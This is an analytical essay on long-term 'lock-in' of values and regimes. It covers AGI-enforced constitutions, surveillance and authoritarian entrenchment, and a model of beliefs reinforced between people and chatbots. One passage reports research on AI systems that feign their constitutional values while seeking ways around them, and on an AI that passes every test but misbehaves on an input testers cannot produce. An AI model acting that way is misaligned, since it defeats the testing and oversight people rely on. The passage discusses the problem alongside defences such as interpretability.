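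The probabilities are roughly those that a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours. So in Greaves's example of a secretly permanent dictatorship, lock-in has already occurred, even though the public is still hopeful.

Ord had defined lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are "almost impossible to change". Applying that definition requires deciding who must be able to change them, which is difficult if the rulers are AI systems built not to want those aspects to change. Such a system might be able to repeal a law at any moment and never do so. The newer definition avoids this problem because it depends only on what is likely to happen. But Finnveden and colleagues admit that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled views of people who have thought carefully and would still listen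 to a new argument.

MacAskill considers this the best available definition but prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas in many of the cases that worry him, the rulers could change course but won't. Defining it as a state that persists would also leave out a society stuck in a cycle of booms and busts, since it might never stay in one state for long. He also wants to include events that shape the future without freezing it. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change many times afterwards, but which country had won could still matter for a very long time. On this view, there is no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects of events that could have gone differently.

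### The mechanism, step by step

MacAskill asks readers to imagine that one country, company, alliance or world government dominates the world after AGI arrives, and wants to keep a particular constitution forever. It could proceed as follows:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce the constitution, either by letting it govern directly or by building all police and military AI systems to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes.
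3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check that the systems now doing the work, which have learned and changed, still have the original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

Governments have never lasted anything like a million years, so the proposal has to explain why the things that ended them would stop happening.

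| Past cause of change | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers and generations die | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China | An AGI that doesn't age |
| People forget what founders meant | Nobody can ask the Bible's authors about a new technology | Stored minds that can answer new questions |
| Goals drift | People change their minds under social pressure or after hearing an argument | Checks by the reloaded original |
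| Supporters defect or the public revolts | An army joins a coup or stands aside | Automated forces loyal to the constitution |
| Foreigners intervene | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | World dominance |
| Inventions favour new values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Dominance, or an end to invention |

The four steps don't remove the last two causes. They presuppose that somebody already dominates the world, which is a large assumption.

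The causes also differ in importance. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people didn't age. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing, so a ruler who didn't age would still depend mostly on the automated army and police to stay in power.

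Storing the constitution accurately is the easiest part. If each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of an error in a particular place between checks, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of eleven less than once in two billion checks. Copies in the same building aren't independent, because one fire could destroy them all, so the institution would spread them around the world.

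To enforce a constitution in a changing world, the AGI has to learn, and learning can change its values even if its original goals are stored accurately and the computer makes no errors. The institution could therefore run several copies of the original AGI for each important decision, give them the evidence in different orders, and take a majority vote. This protects against random drift, but not against an argument that would persuade every copy.

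Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently fearful institution could refuse to hear the argument. It could train weaker AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it from other AI systems, and in the extreme case it could stop all philosophy or even all technological progress. Values that would be rejected on reflection might then survive because nobody was allowed to reflect, so the method for making values permanent would also preserve any mistakes in them.

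### How long it could last

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a stable civilisation lasting millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely and so meet few situations its founders had not foreseen. Their claim is conditional on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to create the institution and giving it the means to defend itself.

Natural disasters alone make it doubtful that a civilisation like today's would last a million years. The paper cites Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that a natural disaster causes extinction or permanent collapse. If that risk stayed constant for 10,000 centuries, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting the full million years. The paper predicts that an AI civilisation would do better, since diseases couldn't kill it and it could use nuclear power while volcanic dust blocked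 the sun.

To last billions of years, the institution would have to settle other solar systems before the Earth became uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens at least as powerful as itself. Aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a stable society could last a trillion years. They consider the arguments about storage and defence against outsiders solid, but are less sure that anyone could give an AGI the intended goals and keep them from drifting.

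The institution would also need to prevent rebellion. They report that eight leading AI chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent at 2022 prices. Watching one person around the clock would have cost $87,600 a year, and watching eight billion people about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the bill would fall to $7 trillion, which a rich world government could afford. Computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade in the past. The institution probably wouldn't need to watch everybody, because it mainly has to stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

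### Other ways to stop change

MacAskill describes several other ways a regime or belief could persist, some of which need no AGI judge. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who don't live forever might instead design their successors. They could create a population, mostly of AI systems, that sincerely approves of the regime and so hardly needs surveillance. People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to become so certain of a doctrine that no evidence could change their mind.

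Two of his routes work by reducing competition. In the first, a world dictator would face no foreign rivals and no pressure to justify their moral views to anyone who disagreed. In the second, defending territory might become so much easier than attacking it that nobody could take anything from anyone else. If that were true of star systems, whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely. The rules for dividing up space might then matter for as long as civilisation lasts, even if nobody wanted them to be permanent.

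### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill thinks time is limited even though none of these technologies exists yet, because rulers could use a short period of secure power to obtain a longer one. In his example, the leaders of a new world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to secure a further 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity.

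Whether the rulers reach it depends on how their risk of losing power changes over time. Suppose the first stage lasts 10 years, with a 10% chance that the rulers lose power during it, and each later stage is twice as long as the one before.

| Stages completed | Total years in power | Chance of lasting, if the risk stays at 10% a stage | Chance of lasting, if the risk halves each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
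| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 30 | 81% | 86% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 17 | 1,310,710 | 17% | 81% |

If the risk stays at 10% a stage, the rulers have a surprisingly good chance of lasting a million years, but somebody will eventually remove them. If the risk halves at each stage, their chance of lasting never falls below 81%. By contrast, rulers who renewed a ten-year term, with a 10% risk per term, would have only a 12% chance of lasting two centuries.

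In the version where the risk halves, the opposition has a 19% chance of ever removing the rulers, and more than half of that chance falls in the first ten years. During those years the regime may look like an ordinary government with a secure majority. The point of no return can therefore come well before anyone can build an AGI-enforced constitution, and before any law or machine looks permanent. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests that the American founders might have done so, if the values in their constitution have lasted long enough to shape the first AGI-enforced institutions.

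Finnveden and colleagues also expect stability to come in stages. A government could spread the cost over time, improve its technology, and decide later what to make permanent. There might then be no identifiable moment of lock-in. Rulers might also take the early steps for respectable reasons. If AGI made wars and inventions come much faster, people in power could want a great deal of stability just to live out their own lives. Surveillance introduced to prevent home-made bioweapons could also be used to suppress an opposition party.

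The numbers in the table are invented, and the crucial one is how quickly the risk falls. History offers plenty of rulers who tried to entrench themselves, and MacAskill lists many, from medieval crusades against heretics to Stalin's purges. But no regime has kept making itself safer for thousands of years, so the argument needs AGI to provide better tools at about the time when the old ones would fail. He puts the chance that AI starts to improve itself explosively within ten years at over one in three, in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his paper. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away should worry much less about a government that is secure for the next decade. (Economists have begun to measure whether surveillance already helps a present-day state to entrench itself.)

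### Whether an AGI would keep its values

The economist Robin Hanson disputes that immortality would lead to fixed values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to an earlier version of the argument in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, he adds, but it "consistently rots".

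Programs usually stop working well because the systems around them change while their code stays the same, and programmers keep them useful by rewriting them. Similarly, either an AGI-enforced constitution must be updated, which risks drift, or its surroundings must be kept from changing. A government that dominated the world might be able to prevent such change, but firms and cities never could, so they are a weaker precedent than they seem.

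*Against Coercion* (2026) raises a different problem, that an AI might never adopt the constitution as its own. A system that follows rules because its trainers would otherwise modify it has a reason to treat those rules as outside constraints. According to the paper, advanced systems will pretend to hold the values in their constitutions while looking for ways around them.

Testing might not expose such a system. Finnveden and colleagues describe an AI that would pass every test because it misbehaves only when it receives an input its testers can't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise yet. They propose extra supervision whenever an unprecedented input appears, along with tools for reading the AI's internal computations. They think these tools are more likely than not to become good enough if an institution chooses its AI systems partly for how readable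 they are. They add that the institution needs only human-level AI and can use slow, expensive methods because it has no competitors.

If all of this failed, the public might not get its freedom back. Random drift could eventually loosen the regime, but if the AI had only pretended to share the founders' values, it would control the army. Finnveden and colleagues expect that failing to align AGI would more likely lead to rule by misaligned AI than to politics as usual. So doubts about alignment are a good reason to question whether the founders would get what they wanted, but not to expect a reversible outcome.

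Unlike an AGI-enforced constitution, which would bind a society that could no longer change it, the "constitutions" that AI companies write today bind a product, and the companies can rewrite them. Anthropic published a revised one for its assistant Claude in January 2026, as Reason (2026) reported. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes the US government's efforts to dictate the values that these documents build into AI models.

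Even revisable documents might slow moral change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models what happens when developers give AI systems a fixed set of values. In the model, those values keep pulling different groups of users towards the same centre, even when the users have little influence on each other. If institutions shape users, users shape AI, and AI shapes institutions, the whole society may change more slowly. Sahoo has a similar worry about governments that rely on AGI, because officials have to specify its objectives at a particular time and their moral understanding may later improve. Neither paper shows that the slowdown would be permanent, but it could happen without a dictator or anyone planning it.

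### Whether rivals would remain

Hanson's other main objection is that immortal beings can still compete. He finds it easy to imagine a decentralised world of them, and thinks that MacAskill's argument needs one power to take over everything. He thinks this could conceivably happen only if a single AI improved itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world combined, which he doubts will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

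The point about aliens matters to someone who adds up value over trillions of years, but it doesn't help the next thirty million generations.

The existence of rivals on Earth is a stronger objection. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the claim that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it dominate others indefinitely by every means of power. The country would have to make nuclear retaliation bearable, and they say it is not at all clear that a country could do so. Its rivals might also start a war to stop it from trying. Jedlička adds that countries continue to regulate technology differently, which makes a single worldwide standard for AI unlikely.

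MacAskill's argument does not depend entirely on a world ruler. A single country could adopt an AGI-enforced constitution at home, and its values would persist if it kept its share of power. Two countries could also build their armies to obey a treaty, provided each could verify the other's AI systems. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* considers using AI to arbitrate and enforce long-term agreements. These arrangements would be easier to set up than world domination, but they would leave countries exposed to foreign pressure. Competition could favour countries with more flexible constitutions, forcing rigid ones to adapt or shrink. Only a large and lasting advantage for defence would protect them from this.

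Hanson notes that competition can also narrow the range of values on its own, because values that help their holders win become more common. Having many rivals therefore does not guarantee that a wide range of options will remain.

### Guarding against lock-in

In his book, MacAskill wanted humanity to spend centuries reflecting on its values before doing anything irreversible. To protect that period, he proposed limits on competition, such as international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He acknowledged that people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more thorough lock-in, which he called the "lock-in paradox".

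Hanson replies that any body strong enough to enforce such limits on every country could itself become a permanent ruler, and that MacAskill does not consider this danger. He expects values to converge eventually under competition, but much faster if people empower a central authority to regulate that competition. His objection to central enforcement is the most damaging one, because it applies to the remedy whether or not AGI ever takes over.

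MacAskill's later proposals partly address it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he recommends spreading power among several countries and companies, and warns that a single project to build superintelligence would increase the risk of autocracy. He also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed the same for every law and constitution, with a limit of 19 years. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later.

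An expiry date works only if somebody outside the institution can refuse to renew it. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler the power to rule by decree for four years, and in 1937 a parliament under complete Nazi control extended it. Jefferson's 19 years would also be too long in MacAskill's example, where the leaders need just 10 years to secure the next 20. He suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation, so it would expire sooner if AI sped events up.

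### When permanence is worth having

Finnveden and colleagues argue that extreme stability is feasible, but they don't claim that it is likely. Perhaps hardly anyone would want an institution that they could never change, or perhaps most people would reach similar values after enough thought. They also don't claim that lock-in is bad in itself. Some lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, but people might also want to lock in basic human rights for as long as possible. The countries in Patell and Guest's study would presumably welcome a permanent guarantee that the United States could not use AI to destroy them, since they can't rely on the intentions of future American governments.

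Some work on the subject makes badness part of the definition of lock-in. *Here Are The Pathways*, a 2026 post by the founder of Formation Research, uses the term for a feature of the world, "typically a negative element of human culture", that becomes stable for centuries or longer. When a commenter objected that concentrated power might be fine in the hands of an AI with good values, the founder agreed that it isn't inherently bad, but preferred to focus on preventing the worst outcomes because they are easier to identify. That is reasonable for choosing research projects, but treating every lock-in as bad when setting priorities more generally can lead to the worst available choice.

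Suppose a society's present constitution would lead to a future worth 60 out of 100. If the society leaves its constitution open to change for a century, it has a 50% chance of finding one worth 100, and otherwise keeps the present one. During that century, though, there is a 30% chance that a faction seizes power and permanently imposes a future worth nothing.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
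|---|---|---|
| Lock in the whole constitution now | 60 | 60 |
| Lock in nothing | 0.70 × 80 | 56 |
| Lock in only a ban on seizing power, which cuts the risk to 5% | 0.95 × 80 | 76 |

If the society counted every lock-in as a harm, it would lock in nothing, which has the lowest value of the three options. That would be the right choice if nobody could seize power, because keeping the question open would then have a value of 80. The best choice here is the ban in the last row, a narrow lock-in that protects people's ability to change everything else. Hanson's objection applies to this option, because whoever enforces the ban might also seize power. If that raised the total risk above 25%, locking in the present constitution would be better than the ban, and above 30% even locking in nothing would be better.

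MacAskill had earlier argued against always putting extinction first. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) extend that argument to existential risk as a whole. In *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, they say that people could influence whether and when lock-in happens, and what becomes locked in. Anyone applying the criterion therefore has to consider what a lock-in preserves and which mistakes people could still correct, as well as how long it will last.

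Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that is stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. This is the most attractive form of lock-in, but its merits depend heavily on the procedure for change. The US Constitution has always allowed amendments if three quarters of the states ratify them. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states permitted slavery, and any nine states could block an amendment to abolish it. Abolition came only after a civil war. An AGI that enforced the amendment rule and had the power to prevent any war could have kept slavery legal for as long as nine states wanted it.

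## Facial recognition and the entrenchment of authoritarian rule

Police in authoritarian states have been buying facial recognition for over a decade, and economists have measured whether it helps their governments stay in control. Arguments about an AI-enforced constitution rely on invented numbers, because nobody has built one. The economists' results concern a slower process than the one MacAskill imagines. In this slower process, a regime gets harder to remove each year without anyone planning for it to last forever.

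### How early accidents settle later outcomes

The theory behind this kind of entrenchment comes from economics. A choice has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people make it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people who arrive in random order and choose between two technologies that both improve as they gain users. Half the people naturally prefer one technology and half the other.

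Suppose newcomers value the technology they naturally prefer 10 points more than the other, and each existing user adds 1 point to a technology's value. Once one technology leads by more than 10 users, even newcomers who naturally prefer the other choose the leader, so its lead can only grow. Random arrivals produce such a lead after 121 newcomers on average. Arthur showed that the winner need not be the better technology and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it.

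The role of chance is easier to see with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw has a two in three chance of being red. The share of red balls eventually settles, and at the start every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The first draw moves the share from 50% to 67% or 33%, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The colour drawn first has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority.

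If 70% of the balls in the urn are red at some point, the implications for the future depend on how many balls it holds.

| Balls in the urn | Red | Blue | Final red share (95% range) | Blue balls needed to restore an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 40–93% | 4 |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 61–79% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 67–73% | 400 |

The range of likely outcomes shrinks, which is how Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in. But someone from outside could still restore the even split by adding enough blue balls. The number needed keeps rising, and the red majority is irreversible only if no one can add that many.

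The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that increasing returns are likely to be common in politics. He gave four reasons, listed in Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008). Politics depends on collective action, so joining an opposition makes little sense unless others join too. Institutions are dense, and people arrange their lives around them. Those in power can use their authority to gain more of it, for instance by rewriting election rules. Politics is also complex and opaque, so people struggle to tell which decision caused a failure. Facial recognition is most relevant to collective action and the use of authority, because it helps rulers identify the people who would organise against them.

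Critics think scholars have stretched the theory too far. Page (2006) complained in *Path Dependence* that the term had come to cover almost any process where someone could claim to find increasing returns. Crouch (2002) objected that a theory inspired by urns risks being too deterministic, since major change does sometimes happen. People overthrow governments, for example, while the rules of the urn stay fixed.

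### What Chinese police bought after unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition and authoritarian rule reinforce each other in China. They counted 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between facial recognition firms and public security agencies, mostly police. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

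They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, from quarter to quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its purchases of police facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on their summary figures, that is roughly 0.7 extra contracts after 18 extra incidents, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases increased only slightly before the unrest and much more after it.

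Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore predicted unrest from the weather, which affects whether people protest but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. They used an algorithm to select the combinations of weather conditions that best predicted unrest, such as thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

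That estimate is probably too high. The method divides the data at random, and repeating it with 100 different divisions gave a median estimate of 0.24. The weather alone didn't strongly predict local unrest, so the method relies heavily on knowing whether there was unrest elsewhere. Still, the estimates consistently suggest that local police respond to unrest by buying facial recognition.

The effect of the purchases on unrest is harder to measure because the places with the most unrest buy the most facial recognition, so a simple comparison would make the technology look useless or worse. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how prefectures responded to weather that favoured unrest. Where police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought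 more high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone had no such effect.

Beraja and colleagues found no comparable effect from facial recognition bought by other public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks. This counts against the possibility that well-run local governments both buy more technology and have calmer streets, and it makes their explanation more convincing. The evidence for suppression is still weaker than the evidence for purchases. Their main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although it passes the usual 5% test when they control for population. It also concerns only the part of unrest that varies with the weather, so it does not mean that facial recognition prevents a quarter of all protests.

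Police departments also hired fewer officers after buying the technology, and a larger share of their new hires worked at desks. This is a small sign that the state may come to depend less on people's cooperation, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Whether the cycle sustains itself

The suppliers also gained. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that got their first police contract just after a quarter of above-median unrest. Over the next two years, these firms produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of those were for commercial customers. The firms were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another public body in a place with similar unrest.

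Some of the gain may simply have come from winning a large contract. The police suppliers produced about 10 more products than firms that won non-police contracts, but this advantage fell to four and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for firm size and contract value. Beraja and colleagues think the adjustment removes too much, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm innovate.

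Beraja and colleagues conclude that a regime and an industry can sustain each other. Unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, the purchases help firms develop more of it, and the technology makes the regime more secure. But if facial recognition reduces unrest, the police have less reason to buy the next system, which slows the cycle. The returns increase only if new software makes control more effective or cheaper. They counted the new products but didn't measure whether these suppressed later unrest any better than the old ones.

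"AI-tocracy" is more cautious than its title suggests. It does not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, and it notes that the cycle in which AI and autocracy reinforce each other is not inevitable, since the threat of expropriation may still discourage innovation. Its evidence supports entrenchment over the six or seven years studied, but can't show whether the regime became less likely to lose power, because the regime stayed in power throughout that period.

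### Exports, fading effects and false alarms

Later research examined whether the technology strengthens other authoritarian governments. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 from China and 215 from the United States. They compared China's exports of surveillance AI with its exports of other advanced technologies. For surveillance AI, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy from China. American exports had no such bias.

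Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, and the quality of their elections tended to decline at the same time. This extends the finding about purchases in China to other countries, but it doesn't show that the imports damaged the elections. A government frightened by unrest might buy cameras and harass the opposition in the same year without either causing the other.

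The most important newer evidence on how long surveillance keeps working comes from *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2026), which uses two pilot surveillance projects in China that coincided with national social surveys. New surveillance made people considerably more compliant, but the effect faded as they got used to it and reassessed the risks of disobeying. Even reinforced surveillance could not sustain the initial increase. If this is typical, surveillance has diminishing returns, at least for everyday obedience, and the government has to keep spending just to slow the decline in compliance.

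That doesn't contradict *AI-tocracy*, because obeying everyday rules is different from staying away from a protest. But Beraja and colleagues added old and new contracts together, so their estimates can't show whether a system loses its effect as it ages.

Fear of surveillance may also have modest effects on what people say. In a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, Karpa (2026) found that a reminder of government surveillance reduced responses to sensitive questions by about three percentage points. Respondents may already have been afraid, in which case the experiment measured only the effect of additional fear. Deterrence can also be uneven. oiip's *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* describes people leaving protest movements because of the consequences for their families, while others who tolerate more risk continue.

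Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that no regime can escape the limits of prediction. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police pursue everyone flagged, they waste resources and make enemies, but if they raise the threshold for an alert, they miss real opponents.

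Better accuracy would change this a great deal, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can. At 99.99% accuracy, the same scan would flag about 100 innocent people, and the police could check them by hand. Their other reasons are harder to dismiss. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials falsify the data it learns from. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI is good at finding a person the state already suspects, which may be all a regime needs to stop people from organising a protest.

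### Regimes that fell and programmes that ended

East Germany is a useful test of whether surveillance can make a regime permanent. In 1989 its secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 people, and a large network of informers. The regime collapsed that autumn anyway. Around 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, and the security forces did not stop them. Syria's Assad family stayed in power for over fifty years, until rebels took Damascus in December 2024.

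These cases show that a regime can fall even after decades of rule and heavy surveillance, but not how often this happens. Neither country had facial recognition on China's scale. Democracy Digest cites an estimate by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright that the typical dictatorship lasted around 10 years between 1946 and 2000, and has lasted nearly 25 since. If we treat these figures as averages and assume that the chance of a dictatorship ending was the same every year within each period, that yearly chance fell from 10% to 4%. At 4%, half of all dictatorships would fall within about 17 years, and fewer than 2% would last a century.

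Digital technology also probably did not cause the whole change. The estimate appeared in 2020, when a dictatorship that began in 2000 could have lasted only about 20 years. An average of nearly 25 years must therefore include time in power before the digital tools arrived.

China's pandemic controls are an example of a government withdrawing digital control without losing power. A green, yellow or red "health code" on people's phones determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest about their missing savings. Protests against the restrictions spread nationwide that November, and on 7 December the government announced a broad relaxation. Public pressure could therefore still reverse a major policy, but the authorities then detained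 or pressured some of the protesters.

Events in Iran support both sides. The government installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, yet women kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. The cameras did not prevent the uprising, but the regime survived it by having armed men fire on the crowds. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Iran differs from Leipzig in that its security forces were willing to use violence. Facial recognition can help security forces identify whom to arrest, but it doesn't make them loyal, so change is still possible if they refuse to fire. The automated army in MacAskill's scenario would remove that possibility.

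Democracies have a better record of ending surveillance programmes. Britain abolished its identity cards after the 2010 election and destroyed the register behind them. In 2015 the US Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The US city of Portland banned facial recognition in public spaces, although *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) reports that the ban did not stop a developer from building a private tool to identify police officers. Such bans can also be reversed. In 2021 Virginia largely prohibited local police from using facial recognition, but it allowed them to use it again the following year.

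All of these reversals depended on elections, legislatures or courts that the government didn't control. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Nikolay Glukhin, whom the police had identified through the Moscow metro's surveillance system after he demonstrated alone. But Russia had left the court's jurisdiction the year before, so the ruling did little for anyone else in Moscow. The people watched by a camera network in Moscow may therefore be unable to reverse it, even if the same network could be reversed in Portland.

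### Telling slow change from lock-in

A regime that is merely hard to remove and one that is locked in can look the same for decades. If surveillance only slows political change, the yearly chance that the regime falls should drop and then level off, perhaps at 2%. But if the regime is approaching lock-in escape velocity, that chance should keep dropping as the regime accumulates technology.

Comparing whole countries would take a very long time. Suppose researchers followed 100 dictatorships for ten years, and heavy surveillance halved the yearly chance of collapse from 4% to 2% in 50 of them. They could expect about 17 of the lightly monitored regimes to fall and about 9 of the heavily monitored ones. That difference would usually fall just short of statistical significance, and even if it were significant, it would show only that surveillance delays collapse. To find out whether the yearly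 chance of collapse was still dropping, researchers would need several more decades or many more countries.

Local data could provide an answer sooner. Facial recognition systems can stop working when contracts expire, suppliers go bankrupt, or sanctions cut off spare parts. Researchers could check whether unrest returns to its earlier level in prefectures where this happens. If it does, the regime's control depends on constant maintenance and is reversible at that level. If unrest stays low for years after the systems fail, surveillance has caused a change that removing it does not reverse, perhaps by breaking up the groups that used to organise protests.

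*A Diagnostic for Lock-in* (Kattuman and Lewis, 2007) uses an urn model to re-examine the common claim that a small lead in market share puts a firm on course for monopoly. Researchers could similarly study whether authoritarian rule is becoming harder to reverse by tracking how many demonstrators it takes to win a concession. If it took 10,000 to win one from a city government in 2015 and 12,000 in 2025, the regime has become slightly more entrenched. If the number doubles every few years, it will eventually exceed the city's population, and residents' protests alone will no longer be enough.

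Researchers would also need to track surveillance systems separately from the rulers who built them. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, fell in 2011 after nearly thirty years in power, and a former army chief became president in 2014. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (2026), by the campaign group EFF, describes security agencies across the region responding to the 2011 uprisings with new surveillance tools and permanent monitoring infrastructure. A data set that recorded only the fall of presidents would count Egypt as a recovery.

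## Beliefs reinforced between people and chatbots

Chatbots could have a more lasting effect than surveillance because they could change people's beliefs, even if no ruler plans it. Surveillance can stop people from acting on their beliefs, but they may keep those beliefs in private and act on them again once the surveillance fails.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that people and large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, may reinforce each other's beliefs until a whole population confidently agrees on something false. It is the most direct attempt so far to model and measure this kind of process.

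### Counting the same evidence twice

Developers train LLMs on what people write, the LLMs influence their users, and developers then train new versions on what those users write next. Suppose Ann sees a crack in a bridge and tells a chatbot that the bridge is unsafe. If developers train the next version on conversations like hers, its answer about the bridge will partly reflect her remark, but she will take it as a second opinion. She becomes more confident and writes about the bridge again, which influences the version after that, so the same crack is counted as evidence several times.

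In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, a group of people and AI systems all estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, everyone takes a new measurement, with some random error, and combines the average of their own measurements with the beliefs that others report. The weight they give a reported belief depends on trust. A trust of 0 means ignoring the belief, 1 means treating it as equal to one's own, and 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as certain as reported. Nobody considers that a reported belief may already include their own earlier opinion.

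These trust levels form a matrix, whose spectral radius is the factor by which circulating beliefs eventually gain weight each round. If the factor is below 1, everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, at least one member of the group never does. When many people consult a single AI and don't talk to each other, either all of them converge on the truth or none do, and the factor is

*√(number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI)*

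With 100 people and a trust of 0.1 in each direction, the factor is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 1. According to the paper's proof, the group still converges on the truth at that point, although in the paper's simulations it becomes overconfident along the way. Any higher factor causes lock-in. For example, if trust rises to 0.11 in each direction, the factor is 1.1 and the whole group settles on a false answer.

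The threshold depends heavily on group size. With 10,000 people, trust of just over 0.01 in each direction is enough. With one person and a private assistant, trust must exceed 1, so they would have to trust each other more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues are right that personalised assistants could still create an echo chamber for each user, but this would take ten times as much trust as in the group of 100.

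They acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, which could cancel the effect of group size entirely. For example, if the AI's trust in each of its 100 users were 1/100, the factor would be the square root of the users' trust in the AI, and lock-in would again require users to trust the AI more than themselves.

### How large the error is and how long it lasts

The theorem as printed refers to each person's private estimate, but this must be a mistake, because that estimate is the average of the person's own measurements and so approaches the truth whatever the AI does. The proof concerns the belief people hold after consulting the AI. The difference matters for recoverability because everyone in the model keeps the evidence that would correct their belief.

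The proof also shows only that the error never disappears, so a locked-in belief could be permanently wrong by too little to matter. Suppose a person and an AI both take measurements and trust each other at 1.1. Even after many thousands of measurements, their shared belief is only about as accurate as an average of 42. If a single measurement is typically off by 10, the belief stays off by about 1.5. With a trust of 2, the belief is only about as accurate as an average of five measurements and stays off by more than 4.

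The error is also easier to reverse than the word "lock-in" suggests. After 50 rounds at a trust of 1.1, the person and the AI are each as confident as if they had about 12,300 measurements, although they have made only 100 between them. If they then lower their trust to 0.5, the old belief falls below a tenth of the total weight after 10 rounds. This takes 47 rounds at a trust of 0.9, and one round if the person ignores the AI altogether. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to trust that changes over time, but they prove lock-in only for groups whose growth factor is above 1 in every round.

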